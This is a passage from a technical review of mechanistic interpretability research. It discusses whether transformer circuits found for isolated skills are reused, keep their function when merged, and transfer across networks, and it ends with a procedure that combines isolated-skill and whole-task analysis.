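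The most relevant test mixed elements that the models had trained on in separate phases. A six-layer ALBERT scored about 35% on the fifth variable, little better than chance. It reached nearly 60% when training repeated some examples from earlier phases, and 85% when it trained on the mixed problems from the start. So even a model that seemed to have learned a general loop did not reliably combine what it had learned separately. Gradually introducing mixtures during training closed the gap for ALBERT but not for BERT.

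Musat and colleagues show mathematically how a shortcut can hold back a general mechanism. Their two-layer transformer can predict the second token of a pair either by remembering common pairs or by using an induction head to find the pair in the prompt. Let r be the share of queries about rare tokens, which the network can't memorise, and v the share of common queries where the prompt contradicts the remembered pair. Once the network has memorised the common pairs, the training signal for the induction head shrinks by a factor of about

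r + (1 − r) × v

If r and v are both 10%, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction head receives about a fifth of the signal it would otherwise get.

Whether a model uses a known mechanism in a new task therefore depends on what its training rewarded, and researchers have to test for this in each new task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) recommends assuming neither reuse nor its absence. Its experiments took a set of attention heads from symbolic problems, tested them on problems in ordinary language, and found partial reuse. But both kinds of problem have yes-or-no answers, so the shared heads may handle only the answer.

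### Do mechanisms keep their function when combined?

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provided early evidence that two tasks can share most of a circuit. It compared indirect object identification in GPT-2 Medium with questions about coloured objects, such as giving the colour of the pencil after reading that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. In both tasks, some attention heads detect a repeated word and others copy an answer from the prompt. Of the 32 heads that mattered most in either task, 25 mattered in both.

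Despite this overlap, the model always preferred the right name but gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three colours. Much of the difference came from three "inhibition" heads, which steer the copying heads away from the repeated name in the name task. In the colour task, they were active but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one.

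Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The copying heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

The rise shows that the inhibition heads affect the copying heads in the same way in both tasks. It doesn't mean that the model could have answered these questions by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. The inhibition heads kept their function but received a poor signal. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about which object the question concerns isn't ready when the inhibition heads need it. Studying inhibition alone would not reveal this problem, because it involves the timing of two skills.

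Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) combined circuits directly. In *Circuit Compositions*, they trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing a string of symbols, then searched for a circuit for each. For example, "repeat" writes the string twice, "reverse" writes it backwards, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, "shift" moves the first symbol to the end, and "echo" doubles the last symbol. They merged two circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one.

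| Circuits | Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | fails | fails | 78% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | lower | lower | 33% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |

The complete model had already learned every operation in the table, with over 95% accuracy on each. A merged circuit contains more of that model than either of its parts, so the one in the first row may have recovered some of the model's own echo mechanism, even though the result looks like two skills producing a third.

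In the last row, merging in the swap circuit more than halved accuracy on a task that the reverse circuit could do almost perfectly. Some of this loss may come from the procedure, because it set neurons outside the merged circuit to their average values from the first circuit's task.

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) found similar interference and a way to limit it. They used HuBERT, a model of spoken language, and 39 circuits that each detect one English vowel or consonant in a syllable. Simply merging the circuits worked badly because dense circuits swamped sparse ones and connections that helped one circuit harmed another.

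To balance the densities, they multiply each circuit's part of a weight matrix by t/d, where d is the share of the matrix that the circuit uses and t is the geometric mean of the circuits' shares. If one circuit uses 2% and another 18%, t is 6%, so the first circuit's part is multiplied by 3 and the second's by one third. To limit interference, they merge one matrix at a time and undo a merge if it lowers any circuit's F1 score by more than 0.02.

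The order of merging also affects accuracy. Separate circuits identified the vowel correctly in 82.3% of cases. Adding the vowels to one growing cluster reduced this to 77.9%, while merging them in pairs, then fours and so on gave 81.8%.

Finally, Wei and colleagues built a pipeline that transcribes whole syllables, which none of the 39 circuits can do. An extra circuit determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and the merged modules then identify each sound. The pipeline got 64.8% of syllables right, compared with 66.0% for the same pipeline with separate circuits.

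This is the best evidence so far that mechanisms found separately can work together on a task they weren't trained for. But the researchers designed the pipeline themselves and kept only merges that passed a test, and nobody does this kind of checking inside a trained network. The task is also easier to divide than most symbolic reasoning, since the vowel can be identified without knowing the consonant. In the variable program, each lookup needs the result of the one before.

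### What selects among the mechanisms?

In CircuitTree, researchers chose the component that directs the input to the right module, but in networks that learn a whole task, researchers usually understand this component least. The variable-chain network follows its first-line heuristic unless the heuristic would fail, and researchers don't know how it does this. The path-finding network falls back on a one-step look-ahead when the goal is far away, and the chess network's late layers can override a correct look-ahead. The copying head in the algebra network raises some logits and lowers others. In all these cases, researchers know the competing mechanisms and often know when each one prevails, but they can't fully trace the computation behind the outcome.

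The network may choose between mechanisms without a separate selector, because every mechanism adds its contribution to the same residual stream and the network outputs the token with the highest total logit. Suppose that following the chain adds 4 to the logit of "apple" and a heuristic adds 3 to the logit of "pear". The network answers "apple". If the heuristic adds 5 on another input, the network answers "pear", although both mechanisms work as before. To predict the answer, researchers would need to know how much each mechanism contributes on each input, which a description of the two mechanisms doesn't provide.

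The usual way of isolating a skill makes it harder to see how a model selects which skill to use. Mean ablation preserves whatever a set of similar prompts has in common. In indirect object identification, every prompt calls for a name. Miller and colleagues note that a circuit found with mean ablation therefore leaves out the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include it. The choice of ablation method partly defines the task being explained. In a larger task, what the prompts have in common here can vary, so an explanation also has to cover the missing mechanism.

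A mechanism found in an isolated skill therefore gives researchers something specific to look for in the larger task, but they can't assume that the mechanism is present there or that it determines the answer.

### Does whole-task analysis show what the model really does?

Studying a network while it performs the complete task avoids some of these problems, because training, rather than the researcher, determines the mechanisms, and they have already developed together. Most existing studies do not fully support the claim by proponents that this approach shows what the model really does, partly because the studies leave much unexplained.

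In the algebra task, the programs' total coverage nearly matches the network's accuracy, but this doesn't show that the two solve the same problems. In other tasks, faithfulness scores can reveal much larger gaps between a circuit and the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences whose beginnings allow more than one reading. In a Gemma model, the circuit for one kind of sentence reproduced only 7% of the model's preference between continuations, and the circuit for another kind reproduced 23%. In Pythia-70M, one circuit's preference was about three and a half times as strong as the full model's. This mismatch is also a failure, because the circuit must be missing components that normally weaken the preference.

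An incomplete explanation can still be useful, but how useful depends on whether the unexplained part is spread evenly across inputs or concentrated in some of them. A circuit that is slightly inaccurate on every input may still predict nearly all of the model's answers, whereas one that fails completely on a tenth of inputs will mislead anyone who relies on it for those inputs. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average, but few whole-task studies do.

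Many of these studies also cover less than the whole task. Researchers first looked for look-ahead in chess using only puzzles the network solved, and the analysis of the path-finding network used only one convenient ordering of the edges. Merullo and colleagues' accuracy figures for the colour task cover all 1,000 questions, but to make the comparison fair, they measured how their intervention changed attention only on the 496 that the model had already answered correctly. Their internal evidence therefore excludes the questions the model had got wrong.

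The labour involved also limits how often researchers can check their work. Miller and colleagues note that finding circuits has traditionally taken much human effort. After work like sorting the Sokoban network's channels by hand, few teams repeat the whole analysis on a second network.

Automatic searches reduce the effort, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found that they return a different circuit each time. Someone also has to choose which parts the search considers. The search by Musat and colleagues takes only minutes, but it works on a list of 1,428 possible actions that they derived from a theory of one class of tasks. Nobody has a comparable list for a word problem or a legal argument.

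A full explanation of one network may not fit another. Small networks can solve a problem differently from large ones, and even induction becomes more complex in models with more layers and feed-forward components, according to Barez and colleagues. When Merullo and colleagues moved from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, they found the same circuit for indirect object identification, with one notable change. In the small model, the heads that lower the logits of names attend to all the names, which may hedge the prediction. In the medium model, one such head attends only to the repeated name and is the most important head in the circuit.

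Networks of the same size can also form different circuits. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such networks with different starting weights and found sharp boundaries between some of the outcomes. The results were hard to predict from the parts. Networks tended to use layers 1 and 2 only if a component of the circuit in layers 2 and 3 also started out strong, probably because that circuit held back the one in layers 1 and 3.

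All three versions perform the same two steps, though. An explanation in terms of steps is more likely to fit another network than a list of layers and heads is. But researchers can't intervene on a step until they have found the components that perform it, so they have to repeat at least that part of the analysis for every network.

### Using each approach to check the other

Studying isolated skills and studying whole tasks tend to lead to different errors, so each approach can expose mistakes in the other. The table lists the claims each approach can support, the error that most often follows, and a test that would reveal it.

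| Approach | What it can establish | Typical error | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated skill | Some circuit is sufficient for the skill on the test inputs | Treating that circuit as the only one | Repeat the search and exchange circuits between conditions |
| Isolated skill | A network is able to perform the skill | Assuming that it does so in a larger task | Intervene on the same circuit, unchanged, in the larger task |
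| Isolated skill | A component has a certain effect in one setting | Giving the component a permanent label, such as "copying head" | Test it on inputs that require a different skill |
| Whole task | A set of algorithms could solve most of the problems | Concluding that the network uses them | Compare answers on problems where the algorithms disagree |
| Whole task | A mechanism contributes to correct answers | Concluding that it determines the answer | Include failures and other input orders and lengths |
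| Whole task | One network works in a certain way | Extending the account to other networks | Repeat the main interventions on another training run and another model |

The following procedure combines the two approaches. The algebra study comes closest to it.

1. Start with the whole task. List the algorithms and shortcuts that could produce the right answer, and write a program for each. For `K = apple, B = K, D = B, print D`, the list should include following the chain and copying the first word after an equals sign.
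2. Build inputs on which the programs disagree. Adding `M = pear` at the beginning is enough here, since only the shortcut then gives "pear". Compare each program with the model problem by problem, including the problems the model gets wrong.
3. Isolate the skills that the model appears to use. Search for each circuit several times, with more than one ablation method, and keep the connections that appear in most runs. Report how the score varies between prompts.
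4. Return to the whole task with these circuits and don't adjust them. Patch or ablate each one, and compare the effect with that of a random set of components of the same size. Then search for a circuit on the whole task itself. Anything important that appears only in the new circuit is something that isolation missed.
5. Set the mechanisms against each other. Use inputs on which they favour different answers, measure how much each contributes to the logits, and find the layer where one overtakes the other.
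6. Write down predictions for new inputs before running them. These should include longer chains, other orders and cases where the explanation implies that the model will fail. An explanation that predicts only successes is hard to distinguish from the assumption that the model is good at the task.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 on a network with different starting weights, and then on a larger model. If the components differ but the predictions still hold, the explanation has identified a shared algorithm. If the predictions fail, it describes only the first network.
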